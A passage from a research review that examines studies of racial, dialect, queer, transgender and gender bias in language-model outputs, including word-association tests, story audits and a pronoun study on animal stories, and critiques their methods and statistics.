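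In the other experiment, they fine-tuned the model on 431 examples that treated "black" and "white" as races. Stereotyped pairings fell to 42.4%, and agreement with the explicit stereotypes fell to between 0.5% and 15.1%, depending on which layers they trained. But one target answer was that White and Black employees often experience workplace policies differently because of "disparities in enforcement and corporate bias". A model trained on such sentences learns about discrimination as well as race, so it is unclear from this experiment which lesson reduced the bias. After fine-tuning on all the layers, the model also failed to give a clear answer on a standard bias test 16.8% of the time, up from 0.7%. Fine-tuning only the early layers kept that figure to 3.7%.

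### Word associations in newer models

The pairing prompts refine a test by Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They gave eight tuned models lists of words to label and scored the answers from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every label fits the stereotype. On a standard benchmark of explicit bias, GPT-4 correctly answered 98% of the ambiguous questions by saying that it lacked enough information. But on the word test, it labelled eight pleasant words "white" and eight unpleasant ones "black", for a score of 1.

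Across the eight models, the study found bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested. The bias was smaller for African names than for the word "black", and absent for Asian and Hispanic names, which is another sign that colour symbolism inflates the scores. All the models had been trained with human feedback, and the study tested them at only one point in time.

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the test on models from 2024 and 2025, using the 15 stereotypes with the most consistent bias. All four model families still showed it. The researchers also checked whether the bias changed when a model reasoned step by step before answering:

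| Model family | Average bias without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1, then o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Of the two large reductions, the Claude result is more informative because it comes from switching reasoning on in a single model, while the GPT result compares two different models. Reasoning changed the association between Black people and guilt the most, and skin tone associations the least, perhaps because the words "dark" and "light" have obvious innocent meanings. It did not significantly change associations unrelated to social groups, such as the one between "cause" and bad events. This fits the idea that aligned models have learned to be cautious about stereotypes but don't always apply that caution. *Could you be wrong* (2025) also supports this idea, reporting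 that ChatGPT recognised the bias in its own word pairings when prompted to reconsider them. Bai and colleagues, however, found that GPT-4 mostly failed to detect bias when they asked it to check its answers.

Dialect is a harder test of the mechanism. If recognising race triggers caution, telling a model that a tweet is in African American English should reduce the bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models rated one tweet at a time, the label reduced the bias in Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3. When they rated both versions side by side, it increased the bias in DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. The results are mixed, although the paper's abstract says that labels only make the bias worse. The models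 rated the tweets, not the people who wrote them, so the label may partly have prompted a judgement about formal English.

### Do the associations predict harmful decisions?

A word list harms nobody directly, so its importance depends on whether the same associations affect decisions about people. Bai and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 write short profiles of two people and then assign them to different roles. GPT-4 tended to recommend the white candidate for an executive job and the Black candidate for a secretarial one. Scores on the word test predicted these choices. A one-point increase multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68, which would raise a 50% chance to about 73%.

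This is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, and the pairs it had just written could have influenced its decision. Some of the decisions were also nearly identical to the word test, such as one that asked which of two children, one Black and one white, should draw "painful" and which should draw "joyful". Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity may limit how well the test reflects real use.

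Hofmann and colleagues tested whether dialect alone changes language models' decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models chose to convict 68.7% of the time if the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in Standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time if the tweet was in African American English and 22.8% if it was in Standard English. No court decides cases this way, but the results show that dialect can alter a model's decision even when race is not mentioned.

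The format of the decision also affects bias. GPT-4 was less biased when it considered one person at a time. In Kondapally and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3's bias was about 52% larger on average when it saw both tweets together. The risk is therefore probably greatest in systems that rank people, such as those that shortlist job applicants. It may be much smaller in ordinary conversation, where OpenAI's name test found very little stereotyping, though that test compared women's names with men's.

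### What carries over to sexuality

The results for race only partly hold for queer people. In Bai and colleagues' study, the models associated gay people with positive words and favoured gay candidates in the decision test. The pattern for transgender people was closer to the one for race. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) ran the word test on seven models with the labels "cisgender" and "transgender". The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in the word test they mostly assigned the negative words to "transgender".

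That finding fits poorly with the proposed mechanism. Unlike "black", which is also a colour, "transgender" has no everyday second meaning, so the models can hardly have overlooked the identity, yet they still reproduced the stereotype. Ignoring identity may explain some hidden associations, but it can't be the only cause.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six language models for a default toward Standard English. A Standard English continuation was more predictable for all six, even after a passage in African American English. When the models had to choose between two continuations, most still chose the standard one. Microsoft's Phi-4 did so 59.9% of the time. The default is not inevitable, however, since Google's Gemma-3 chose African American English 63.4% of the time. Tuning may not be the cause, because untuned GPT-2 also predicted Standard English better.

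The staged comparisons by Sun and colleagues and by Barnhart and colleagues did not cover sexual orientation. Researchers could adapt the pairing test to use "straight" and "queer", which both have older meanings unrelated to sexuality, and run it on a base model and its tuned version. They could also examine whether tuning changes how a model represents the word "partner" in a story that doesn't give the partner's gender.

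Even if tuning did make models ignore sexuality, that alone would not explain erasure. In Sun and colleagues' account, caution stops a model from expressing a stereotype. That caution would not lead the model to put two brides in a wedding story, so a model that represented sexuality well could still write about a bride and a groom.

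## What models write about people named as queer

Marked prompts, which name an identity, show what a model writes about queer people when it avoids hostile stereotypes.

Sosto, Martinez Pandiani and Hollink (2026) compared 14 models in *QueerGen*. They combined ten everyday subjects, such as "classmate" and "neighbor", with ten sentence openings, such as "dreams of being a", to make 100 prompts with no identity marker. Adding each of 30 identity markers to each prompt produced 3,000 more. Twenty markers were queer ("lesbian", "nonbinary") and ten were not ("straight", "cisgender"). The models had to complete every sentence with one word.

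### One sentence in three versions

GPT-4o completed "The classmate has earned a living as a" with "teacher". It completed the same sentence with "writer" for "the aromantic classmate" and with "prostitute" for "the allosexual classmate". Aromantic people feel little or no romantic attraction. Allosexual people feel sexual attraction, as most people do, so the study counts the term as non-queer.

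But hardly anyone uses "allosexual" outside discussions of asexuality, and GPT-4o may have reacted only to the "sexual" in the word. "Alloromantic" and "heteroromantic" are similarly rare, so the non-queer prompts are weak evidence of how models write about the majority.

The researchers scored the completions on sentiment (the emotional tone of the added word), regard, toxicity (from Perspective API) and variety (the number of different words per 100 completions). They hid the identity markers from the regard and toxicity classifiers, but some scores were still strange. When DeepSeek R1 completed "the genderqueer individual often behaves like a" with "androgynous", the regard classifier gave the sentence a negative score of 0.95 out of 1.

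The four oldest models generally treated queer subjects worst. These are two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, masked language models from 2018 and 2019, which fill in a missing word using the text around it. Their words for queer subjects had the most negative tone, and usually the lowest regard. BERT Large, for example, completed "The pangender person knows how to" with "kill". (Without the marker it chose "fight", which is not much friendlier.)

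The table gives the most frequent answer for each group of subjects in six of the models.

| Model | Unmarked | Non-queer | Queer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Large | teacher | prostitute | prostitute |
| RoBERTa Base | doctor | lesbian | threat |
| Llama 3 70B | consultant | actor | consultant |
| DeepSeek R1 671B | teacher | teacher | person |
| GPT-4o | teacher | teacher | consultant |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | leader | model | person |

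"Person" was the most frequent answer for queer subjects in five of the 14 models, but it was not the top answer for the other subjects in any of them. "The gay neighbor is a person" is inoffensive but bland and evasive, because it doesn't give the neighbour a job, a hobby or a character.

Whether a prompt named an identity also affected the vocabulary more than which identity it named. On a scale from 0 (the same words in the same proportions) to 1 (no words in common), the answers for queer and non-queer subjects differed by 0.39, and each differed from the unmarked answers by about 0.60. Part of that gap may come from the much smaller number of unmarked prompts.

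Sosto and colleagues describe the closed chat models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each) as more balanced, and often more toxic about unmarked subjects than about queer ones. Their statistics only partly support this. Toxicity differed significantly between the groups in GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but not in the other two. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the clearest differences in negative regard of all 14 models, and both were most negative about queer subjects.

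The closed models also tended to use a narrower vocabulary for queer subjects. The researchers consider this consistent with alignment that makes models careful around sensitive identities, but they suspect that the open models have weaker alignment. If alignment caused the narrowing, the closed models should have larger gaps between groups than the open models, but their gaps were smaller.

The variety scores for marked and unmarked subjects aren't fully comparable either. The 100 unmarked prompts include every combination of subject and opening once. A random batch of 100 queer prompts would include only about 64 of those combinations, with some repeated, which could lower its score.

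All these results use each model's single most likely answer. When the researchers took five answers to each of 300 prompts, the sentiment and regard scores evened out slightly and variety rose sharply, but most of the differences between groups remained. They warn that using only the top answer may exaggerate bias, because models often have less biased answers ranked just below it.

The study can't isolate the effect of safety tuning because the models also differ in size and task. RoBERTa Base has 125 million parameters, while the largest DeepSeek model has 671 billion. The masked models did the task they were trained for, while the chat models followed an instruction to replace a blank. The open chat models have also been tuned, so comparing them with the closed ones doesn't show how tuned models differ from untuned ones.

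Sosto and colleagues suggest that RLHF may explain several patterns but acknowledge that they did not study causes. For example, because "transgender man" and "transgender woman" drew more neutral words than markers such as "genderfluid", they suggest that human feedback protects the word "trans". However, "transgender" alone was not among the exceptions, and it should have been if the word itself were protected.

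### What models associate with gender before tuning

Testing models that have had no safety tuning helps show what the tuning cannot have caused. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025), a University of Oxford study, tested 16 such pretrained models, including GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5 and newer models from Meta and Mistral.

Researchers gave each model an opening such as "The person who has testosterone is" and measured the probability of seven continuations: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" (a term from Indigenous North American cultures). The openings covered ten sex characteristics, including hormones and chromosomes. Every model always ranked "a man" or "a woman" first.

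Larger models linked gender to sex characteristics more strongly. On a scale where zero means no preference for the conventional pairing, the smallest T5 scored 0.42 and Mistral's Mixtral scored 3.22. The rank correlation between size and score was 0.89. Since most people with a prostate are men, a model that predicts text better will probably learn that link. Hafner and colleagues object to the link because it excludes people it doesn't fit. Their objection is about what models ought to learn, and doesn't depend on whether the prediction is usually right.

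They also compared the gender terms with 47 random nouns, such as "windscreen" and "courthouse". In T5's largest tested version, all five terms for transgender and gender-diverse people were consistently less probable than the typical random noun. In Mixtral, this was true of "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". The researchers think such models may not have learned that these words refer to people.

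T5's result fits Dodge and colleagues' prediction about models trained on C4. It can't confirm the prediction, because T5's training task also differed from that of most of the other models, and Llama's training data includes C4 too.

Low probability is also weak evidence that a model hasn't learned what a word means. "Genderfluid" is rare in ordinary text, so a model could have learned its meaning and still assign it a low probability. A fairer test would check whether the word is more probable after "The person is" than after "The car is".

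The last experiment completed openings such as "The person who is nonbinary has" with one of 40 mental or 70 physical illnesses. Compared with the same sentence about a man, the models generally associated terms for transgender and gender-diverse people more strongly with mental illnesses than with physical ones. "Body dysmorphia" was especially common among the strongest associations. The models may have confused this disorder, which involves perceived flaws in one's appearance, with gender dysphoria.

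Hafner and colleagues did not compare these associations with actual rates of illness. Some might reflect real differences, but others clearly do not. For example, GPT-2 associated coronavirus less with transgender people than with men, although its training data ended in 2017, before the COVID-19 pandemic.

A medical view of trans people can therefore arise without any safety tuning. The researchers warn that RLHF could reinforce a narrow view of gender if the raters share it, but they did not test tuned versions. Ovalle and colleagues' experiments with DPO suggest that later training can widen a gap in stigma that the base model already has, though it doesn't always.

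### What queer characters talk about

One-word answers reveal little about how a model portrays someone's life, so *Unequal Voices* examined longer texts from four open, tuned models: Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B. The prompts set up conversations between friends, a landlord and tenant, a doctor and patient, or a supervisor and employee, or exchanges about a professor's letter of recommendation. They described one participant as "a gay man", "a cis man" or just "a man", for instance, and mostly left the topic open. Each model produced 18,600 texts for each of the five settings.

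In one prompt, a friend asks about plans for the holidays. Playing a cis man, Gemma wrote about a small gathering at his ageing parents' home. Playing a gay man, it wrote that his family "don't get it" and that his aunt had asked at Christmas dinner whether his boyfriend was "just a friend". Either reply would be fine on its own, but the researchers are concerned that models repeatedly write about conflict over identity when the character is queer.

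They measured this in three ways. The first used a simple program to guess the character's group from the words in a text, after they had removed the identity terms. In the conversations between friends that Gemma wrote, the program recognised 94% of queer characters, 83% of those marked as straight or cisgender, and 76% of unmarked ones. It recognised queer characters significantly more often than either other group in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and setting.

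These percentages probably overstate the difference. The study lists 20 queer identity phrases, nine non-queer ones and three unmarked ones, so unless the groups were balanced, the program received far more queer texts and could do well on them by defaulting to "queer" in unclear cases. Identity terms were also not fully removed from the texts. "Binary", presumably left over from "non-binary", was among the most predictive words in several of Gemma's settings, and "queer" itself remained in some of gpt-oss's texts.

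The second measure is topic divergence. The researchers used BERTopic to sort the texts into topics, then compared the mix of topics for two groups. If P and Q are the two mixes and M is their average, the divergence is

½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical mixes to a maximum of 1. If 40% of a model's gay characters and 10% of its straight ones talk about family conflict, and the rest talk about holiday plans, the divergence is about 0.09.

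The mix of topics for queer characters differed significantly from both other mixes in every model and setting. But the formula gives the same answer if the two groups are swapped, so it can't show which has the narrower range. Queer characters could score highly because they talk about more subjects than everyone else. To test for narrowness, the researchers would need to measure how evenly each group's texts spread across the topics.

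The words and topics in the generated texts suggest that queer characters' stories centre on identity. Texts about queer characters mentioned pronouns and misgendering more often, and the characters complained more about discrimination, while straight and cisgender employees talked about work. Doctors in these texts tended to discuss hormones, transition or sexual health with queer patients and a wider range of complaints with others. Real patients use the term "trans broken arm syndrome" for doctors asking about a patient's gender when the problem is unrelated, such as a broken arm.

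Letters of recommendation were the main exception. Their topics were similar for all three groups, which shows that a model can know a person's identity without making it the subject. (Even there, "resilience" was one of the words most typical of queer students in both Gemma's and Llama's texts.)

For the third measure, LGBTQ+ raters read 204 texts each from Gemma and Llama, half of them about queer characters, with the identity terms removed. Three raters judged whether each character was queer. The researchers assumed that some texts contain a clear clue and that raters guess at random on the rest. If *c* is the share of queer texts with a clue and θ is the raters' accuracy on those, the chance that all three raters answer "queer" is

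cθ³ + (1 − c)(½)³

In the best fit, *c* was 38% for Gemma and 74% for Llama, and θ was close to 1 for both. That implies unanimous recognition of about 45% of Gemma's queer texts and 77% of Llama's. The researchers counted "undecided" as "queer", which could have inflated these figures, but the estimates of *c* hardly changed when they counted it the other way.

However, raters can recognise a character as queer even when the story is not confined to queerness. If a man mentions that he and his boyfriend are going skiing, raters can easily tell that he is queer, but the story is about skiing. Removing every such clue would make gay characters indistinguishable from straight ones, which is closer to erasure than to fairness. It would have been more useful to ask the raters what each text was mainly about.

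Because the study tested only tuned models, it can't show whether safety tuning caused the focus on identity, but some results hint that it contributed. "Inclusivity" and "affirming" were among the words most typical of queer texts, and they sound more like the language of a model trained to be supportive than ordinary conversation between landlords and tenants. In gpt-oss's medical texts, a topic containing the words "disallowed", "content" and "roleplay" was more common for queer patients than for those marked as straight or cisgender. In its workplace texts, a topic about complying with OpenAI's policy was also more common for queer characters. The model may have been checking the rules more often when a character was queer, though the published tables don't show how large the difference was.

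Google publishes the base version of Gemma 3, so researchers could check whether the same patterns appear before tuning. A base model can't reliably follow instructions to play a role, but it could continue the opening lines of the same conversations.

### QueerAF's questions about trans people

People also ask chatbots about trans people, and the usual complaint is that the answers sound like legal or medical documents. Parsons (2026), in *Revealed*, reported an investigation by QueerAF, a non-profit LGBTQ+ publisher in Britain. The researcher Chloe Turner put 168 questions to each of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and 94% of the 504 answers contained at least one legal or medical term.

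All three chatbots gave a mixture of biological, developmental, psychological or social factors when asked why some people are transgender. Other answers cited the Equality Act, court rulings, the National Health Service or the Cass Review, a report on gender care for children and young people in England. According to QueerAF's *Understand the LGBTQIA+ news* (2026), the Cass Review was a source in roughly 95 answers, around a fifth of those with legal or medical terms, and only a handful of the 95 mentioned that the review is disputed.

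The 94% figure is less striking than it sounds, because an answer counts if it contains a single term. An answer with four paragraphs on trans history and one mention of the NHS would count. Some questions were about policy and healthcare, where legal and medical terms are hard to avoid. A question about why people are trans also invites a scientific answer, and models would probably use "biological" and "developmental" to explain why some people are left-handed too.

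The choice of questions could also have raised the figure. Wareham, who writes QueerAF's newsletter, had asked readers what worried them about AI and said that the publisher particularly wanted to check information about trans rights. More than 180 readers contributed questions and concerns. Turner also created four personas, including Maureen, a mother in her fifties whose child has just come out as trans. The questions are realistic, but they aren't a random sample of what people ask chatbots.

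QueerAF's strongest claim is that the legal and medical framing appeared even when the question was about something else. It gives the example that a question about what "non-binary" means might lead to a paragraph on the legal definition of biological sex. A separate figure for questions that weren't about law or medicine would be much more informative than the overall 94%, especially if compared with results for the same questions about gay people or cisgender women.

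The investigation had expected largely transphobic answers and reported that it was mostly wrong. QueerAF's *In the ‘room of one’ that AI chats create* (2026) says that four in five answers were fully accurate by its rating and two thirds contained nothing acutely harmful. That still leaves about 168 answers that QueerAF considered acutely harmful in some respect. Gemini told Maureen that a school's rule on toilets was "completely normal" and suggested that she make the alternative toilet practical rather than object. (QueerAF opposes generative AI in journalism and launched a membership drive with these findings, but it published the results that went against its expectations.)

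Its other main criticism is that chatbots present hostile and supportive views side by side. When asked how much danger trans women pose to other women in public toilets, Claude answered that the physical risk was "statistically negligible". It then described the subject as highly contested and set out the arguments of campaign groups on both sides. Those arguments went beyond the question, which was about risk. They could help someone trying to understand the news, but they could also make a factual answer seem like one side of an argument.

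*Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter*, an academic study, reached similar conclusions after giving two language models real questions about trans identity from Quora. The answers were generally supportive, even when the questions were very hostile, and much of the remaining prejudice was subtle. DeVito, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University (2026) that chatbots give a "false impression that this is an issue with multiple sides" when the science is settled. That objection is strongest for factual questions, such as how satisfied patients are after gender-affirming procedures. Whether a school should change its toilet rules also depends on law and values, so a chatbot that described only one position would give an incomplete answer.

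Neither project tested a chatbot before and after safety tuning. QueerAF attributes the framing mainly to training data that repeats the British media's usual stories about trans people. Training data is a plausible explanation for medicine too, because Hafner and colleagues found the associations in untuned models. Presenting both sides seems more like something developers teach, but these results don't show whether it is.

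### When mentioning discrimination is accurate

Queer people do face discrimination, however, and many want a model to recognise it. *Unequal Voices* largely accepts this. It gives the example of India, where queer people are more likely than others to experience discrimination at work, and considers it realistic for a model's stories about Indian workplaces to reflect that. It objects when the difference extends to neutral settings or exceeds any documented disparity.

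Suppose that one in five gay men has a difficult holiday because of his relatives' attitudes. A model that never wrote about this would erase a common experience. If four in five of its gay characters had the same trouble, each story would still be believable, but someone who read many of them would get a false picture of gay life. The reply therefore justifies some stories about discrimination, but not any particular number of them. *Unequal Voices* did not compare the models' rates with survey data, so it can't show whether they exceed the real rates, or by how much.

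Realistic rates wouldn't determine what a model should write for a particular person, either. A trans employee preparing a complaint about harassment would want the model to take discrimination seriously, and might feel dismissed by generic advice about communication. The same employee asking for help with a quarterly report probably wouldn't want the model to bring it up. Medical questions are harder because identity sometimes matters to the answer. A trans man's transition is very unlikely to explain a broken arm, but he may need cervical screening, and Hafner and colleagues warn that a model could misdiagnose patients by making wrong assumptions about their anatomy.

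The reply is weakest for the open-ended prompts in *Unequal Voices*, which mentioned no problem. A user who describes a character as gay might expect that to matter to the story, which could explain some of the focus on identity. But it can't easily explain why models treated "gay man" and "straight man" so differently, since both phrases draw attention to sexuality. The comparison is imperfect, because people usually say "straight man" only when sexuality is already the topic. Researchers could avoid this by mentioning the identity in passing, for instance by having a man say his husband is at work before he asks the doctor about a cough.

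## Stories that leave gender or partner unstated

The most direct way to measure a heteronormative default is to count who appears in love stories when the prompt leaves gender or partner unstated. Few studies have done this, and most of the models they tested are now obsolete.

### Love stories from the chatbots of 2023

In *Generative AI and the politics of visibility*, Gillespie (2024) gave five story prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Bard (since renamed Gemini) and two modes of Microsoft's Bing AI, running each prompt 50 times on each tool. The tests took place in March and April 2023, so the results describe early versions of these products.

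One prompt was for a story in which two people meet, fall in love and live happily ever after. Of the 198 stories generated, 177 were about a man and a woman, 20 left out some pronouns but otherwise read like those 177, and one was clearly about a queer couple. More stories ended with a character dying (three) than were clearly about a queer couple.

In another prompt, two people want to marry, their parents object, and they argue at a family gathering. Again, one of the 200 stories had a queer couple, and their parents objected because it would be a same-sex marriage. Gillespie classed 125 of the others as straight and 46 as presumably straight, and could not tell in the remaining 28, which gave the couple no names or pronouns. Bard wrote both queer stories, and the other tools produced none in 298 attempts across the two prompts.

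The chatbots were much more careful about gender when the prompt was about Riley, a teenager whom other students had bullied. They used "they" for Riley in 90 responses, "he" in 43 and "she" in 12, and avoided pronouns almost entirely in 52. Two of those 52 used "Rileyself" in place of a reflexive pronoun. Most of the gendered pronouns came from Bard. Gillespie thinks the avoidance almost certainly results from developers' efforts to handle the politics of pronouns.

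In the happy love stories, however, the same tools nearly always wrote "he" and "she". One reason may be that the user had already chosen the name Riley, which is used for both boys and girls. In a love story the model picks the names, so it can avoid the ambiguity by calling the couple Emma and Jack.

The default gender was sometimes female. Another prompt described someone who faces discrimination at work and goes home to cook a favourite meal, and 195 of 200 responses made that person a woman. One response gave transphobia as the reason for the discrimination, and none gave sexual orientation.

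Users can ask for a queer love story, and Gillespie found that requests for one about two men worked every time. But Gillespie argues that visibility also matters for readers who would never ask.

Gillespie does not present the counts as statistical measures, and 50 runs per tool from one signed-in account can't give precise rates.

### Couples in half a million stories

Shieh, Vassel and colleagues ran a much larger test for *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, collecting 500,000 very short stories from five models between August and November 2023. Eight of their 100 prompts asked for a story about "two American romantic partners", for example going on a date or doing chores together. A program then worked out each partner's gender from pronouns and words such as "wife".

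The paper gives each kind of couple's share of the stories as a ratio to its estimated share of the US population. In GPT-3.5, for instance, couples of two men had a ratio of 0.142. Their estimated population share is 1.75%, so they made up about 0.25% of the couples in the stories. Converting the other ratios in the same way gives these shares:

| Model | A woman and a man | Same-sex | With a non-binary partner |
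|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97.6% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 | 99.2% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| Claude 2.0 | 99.3% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 97.1% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 99.0% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| US population estimate | 94.4% | 3.5% | 2.0% |

Overall, about 260 of 35,600 couples (0.7%) were same-sex, a fifth of the population estimate. The shortfall ranged from a factor of about 2 in Llama 2 to 16 in PaLM 2. According to the paper's abstract, the models are "hundreds to thousands of times" more likely to omit minority characters or place them in subordinate roles, which greatly exaggerates the omission of same-sex couples.

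The population estimate is rough. It comes from a Census Bureau survey that asked about people's sexual orientation and didn't count couples, and the researchers left out bisexual people because they couldn't identify bisexual characters from a single story. People also disagree about whether stories should match the population at all.

The true rates could also be lower than the table suggests. In a check against stories labelled by hand, about 2% of the program's gender labels were wrong. Because nearly all the couples were straight, misreading one partner's gender in one story out of 200 would produce most of the same-sex couples attributed to GPT-4 and Claude. The non-binary column is even less certain, since "they" in a story about two partners usually means both of them, though the researchers gave the program extra training on this problem.

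The paper lists 9,007 couples for GPT-4 and 11,053 for Claude 2.0, but eight prompts with 1,000 runs each can produce at most 8,000 stories per model. The counts may include couples from some of the other romance prompts, in which one partner pays the bills or teaches the other a skill.

Explicit labels were rarer still. A keyword search of all 500,000 stories found nine that described someone as gay, three that described someone as transgender, and none that described someone as lesbian or bisexual, though a character can be a lesbian without the story using the word. The few labeled characters mostly appeared in stories about losing their homes after coming out, often as people for a kind social worker to help. This resembles the focus on hardship in stories from marked prompts, although here the models introduced the identity themselves.

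Shieh and colleagues call the five systems "base models", but ChatGPT and Claude were finished products that their developers had already tuned.

### How much the prompt matters

In the most recent of these couples tests, by Rios-Sialer, none of the 201 love stories about a nurse included a same-sex couple. When the prompt was instead "At the altar, the nurse and", leaving the model to choose the partner, the average same-sex score rose to 0.033, close to the 3.5% in the population estimate. The mention of a wedding may have triggered an association with same-sex marriage, but the experiment did not test why the score rose.

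In some stories, the model departed from the opening it was given. In one, "the nurse and his partner" exchange vows, but the model later mentions "her 6 AM shift" and makes the partner, Sarah, the nurse. This produces a straight couple with a female nurse, which is also what the model usually wrote without an opening.

*Experimental Narratives* (2023) prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with plots based on the Pygmalion myth, in which a sculptor falls in love with his statue. Ten of the 80 stories, or 12.5%, had a same-sex relationship. Both models made the creator a woman in a quarter of their stories. Some of the ten same-sex couples might come from stories that did this but kept the creation female, as in the myth. With so few stories, the true rate of same-sex relationships could be anywhere from about 7% to 21%, but even 7% is well above the rates in ordinary love stories.

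*When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) studied people writing stories with predictive text, which suggests the next few words. Without suggestions, the participants, like language models, defaulted to straight couples. When the lead character was a man, they were more likely to reject a suggestion that would have made the couple queer than one that would have made it straight. The researchers therefore expect that even a system that suggested straight and queer couples equally often would lead to many more straight stories than queer ones. This fits the explanation that models learn the default from human writing.

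### What nobody seems to have tested

None of these studies compares a model before and after tuning. Such a comparison for love stories may exist, but it is not easy to find. The direct evidence on couples is therefore a few audits of finished models, and only Rios-Sialer's is from the past two years.

Two large story studies from 2026 do not fill the gap. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) analysed 62,873 bedtime stories from 16 models and found that stories for sons gave characters more agency and less concern for others than stories for daughters. But the prompts stated the child's gender, so the study did not test what a model assumes when it is unstated. Giskard (2026), an AI testing company, collected more than 650,000 stories from 23 models in ten languages, but each prompt specified one characteristic of the person in the story.

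Safety measures may play a part. In *We Don't Talk About That*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund generated stories in Swedish and English and found that models often treated dominant identities as the default. They also report that safety features may treat discussion of identity as inappropriate. If so, a model that has learned to avoid mentioning sexuality could leave out same-sex couples but still write about a bride and groom, because it would not treat them as a mention of sexuality.

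### Animal stories and the missing females

The best current data on unstated gender come from stories about talking animals. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) gave six models an unfinished line in which an animal says it must go somewhere and then arrives. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and the destination was a farm, kitchen, river or store. The models could add up to three sentences.

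The researchers ran every combination 50 times at each of two or three temperatures (settings for how random the output is), which produced 23,800 stories. They used a program to find the pronouns that referred to the animal. The pronoun was "he" in 40.6% of stories and "she" in 2.2%. Another 38.2% used a neutral pronoun, nearly always "it", and 19% repeated the animal's name instead. Changing the temperature made little difference to these shares.

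The comparison data come from a survey in which 1,327 people had completed almost the same line. The last column of the table gives the share of stories that used "she", out of those that used either "he" or "she".

| Author | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
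| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.9% | 13.4% | 25% |

The models' figure may even be slightly too high. In a check of 200 stories, about one in five of those the program had labelled feminine were neutral.

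Finkley and colleagues argue that "neutrality bites", meaning that a model that avoids gender to be fair can end up erasing women. They suspect that developers use neutrality to counteract known biases. They propose spreading genders more evenly across characters.

### Avoiding gender or preferring males

A shortage of female animals could arise because a model rarely gives animals a gender, or because it makes most of the gendered ones male. A simple calculation separates the two:

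share of stories with a female animal = share with a gendered animal × female share of those

The people in the survey wrote only about the river, so the fairest comparison is with the models' river stories, in which 31.6% of the animals were male and 2.8% were female.

- People: 53.3% × 25.1% = 13.4%
- Models: 34.4% × 8.1% = 2.8%

People were therefore 4.8 times as likely as the models to write a female animal. (The paper's figure of six times compares the survey with the models' stories from all four settings.) Matching people's ratio of "he" to "she" would raise the models' share of female animals much more than matching how often people state a gender. If the models had used people's ratio but still left gender unstated as often as they did, 8.6% of their animals would have been female. If they had stated gender as often as people but kept their own ratio, the figure would have been 4.3%.

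This calculation assumes that avoidance affects both genders equally, but it might not. If a model learned to replace "she" with "it" but kept most uses of "he", the avoidance itself would produce the imbalance. The overall figures would fit that explanation, because the models used "he" about as often as people did, but used "she" much less often and neutral wording more often.

Avoiding gender can't explain why the models wrote so few female dogs. In the river stories, they gave dogs a gender more often than people did (64% against 57%). But across all settings, only 19 of the models' 3,400 dogs were female, compared with 12.7% of the dogs in people's stories.

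Avoiding gender matters far more with cats. People made 16.3% of cats female, but the models gave only 11.4% of cats in the river stories any gender, so their share of female cats would have been lower than people's even if every gendered cat had been female.

The models that avoided gender more often did not consistently have the worst balance. OLMo 3 avoided gender most and came closest to people's ratio of female to male animals, while GPT-5.1 avoided it least and was one of the most skewed. Mistral Medium often avoided gender and was also extremely skewed, with nine female animals, all cats, in 4,200 stories. Six models are too few to establish a general relationship, but these results give little support to the idea that neutrality causes the preference for males.

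Between OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, neutral wording fell from 57% to 33% and the share of male animals rose from 40% to 65%, but the share of female animals dropped slightly. So a developer that only discouraged neutral wording might get more male characters and hardly any more female ones.

The human benchmark also has limits. The respondents were readers of The Pudding, a data journalism outlet, who found the survey through social media or email. Among those who gave their gender, there were more women than men. Readers of another publication might have written fewer female animals, but the result for dogs would still be hard to explain, because the models made almost none of them female.

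### How released training stages could identify the cause

Finkley and colleagues think tuning probably contributed, because models from the same developer behaved very differently. They did not test this, and acknowledge that differences in training data or design could also be responsible. They chose animal stories partly because they expected developers had not adjusted models for them, though training on gender in other contexts could still have affected these stories. But "it" is an ordinary word for an animal, and people also avoided gender in nearly half of their own stories, so safety tuning is not necessary to explain the neutral wording.

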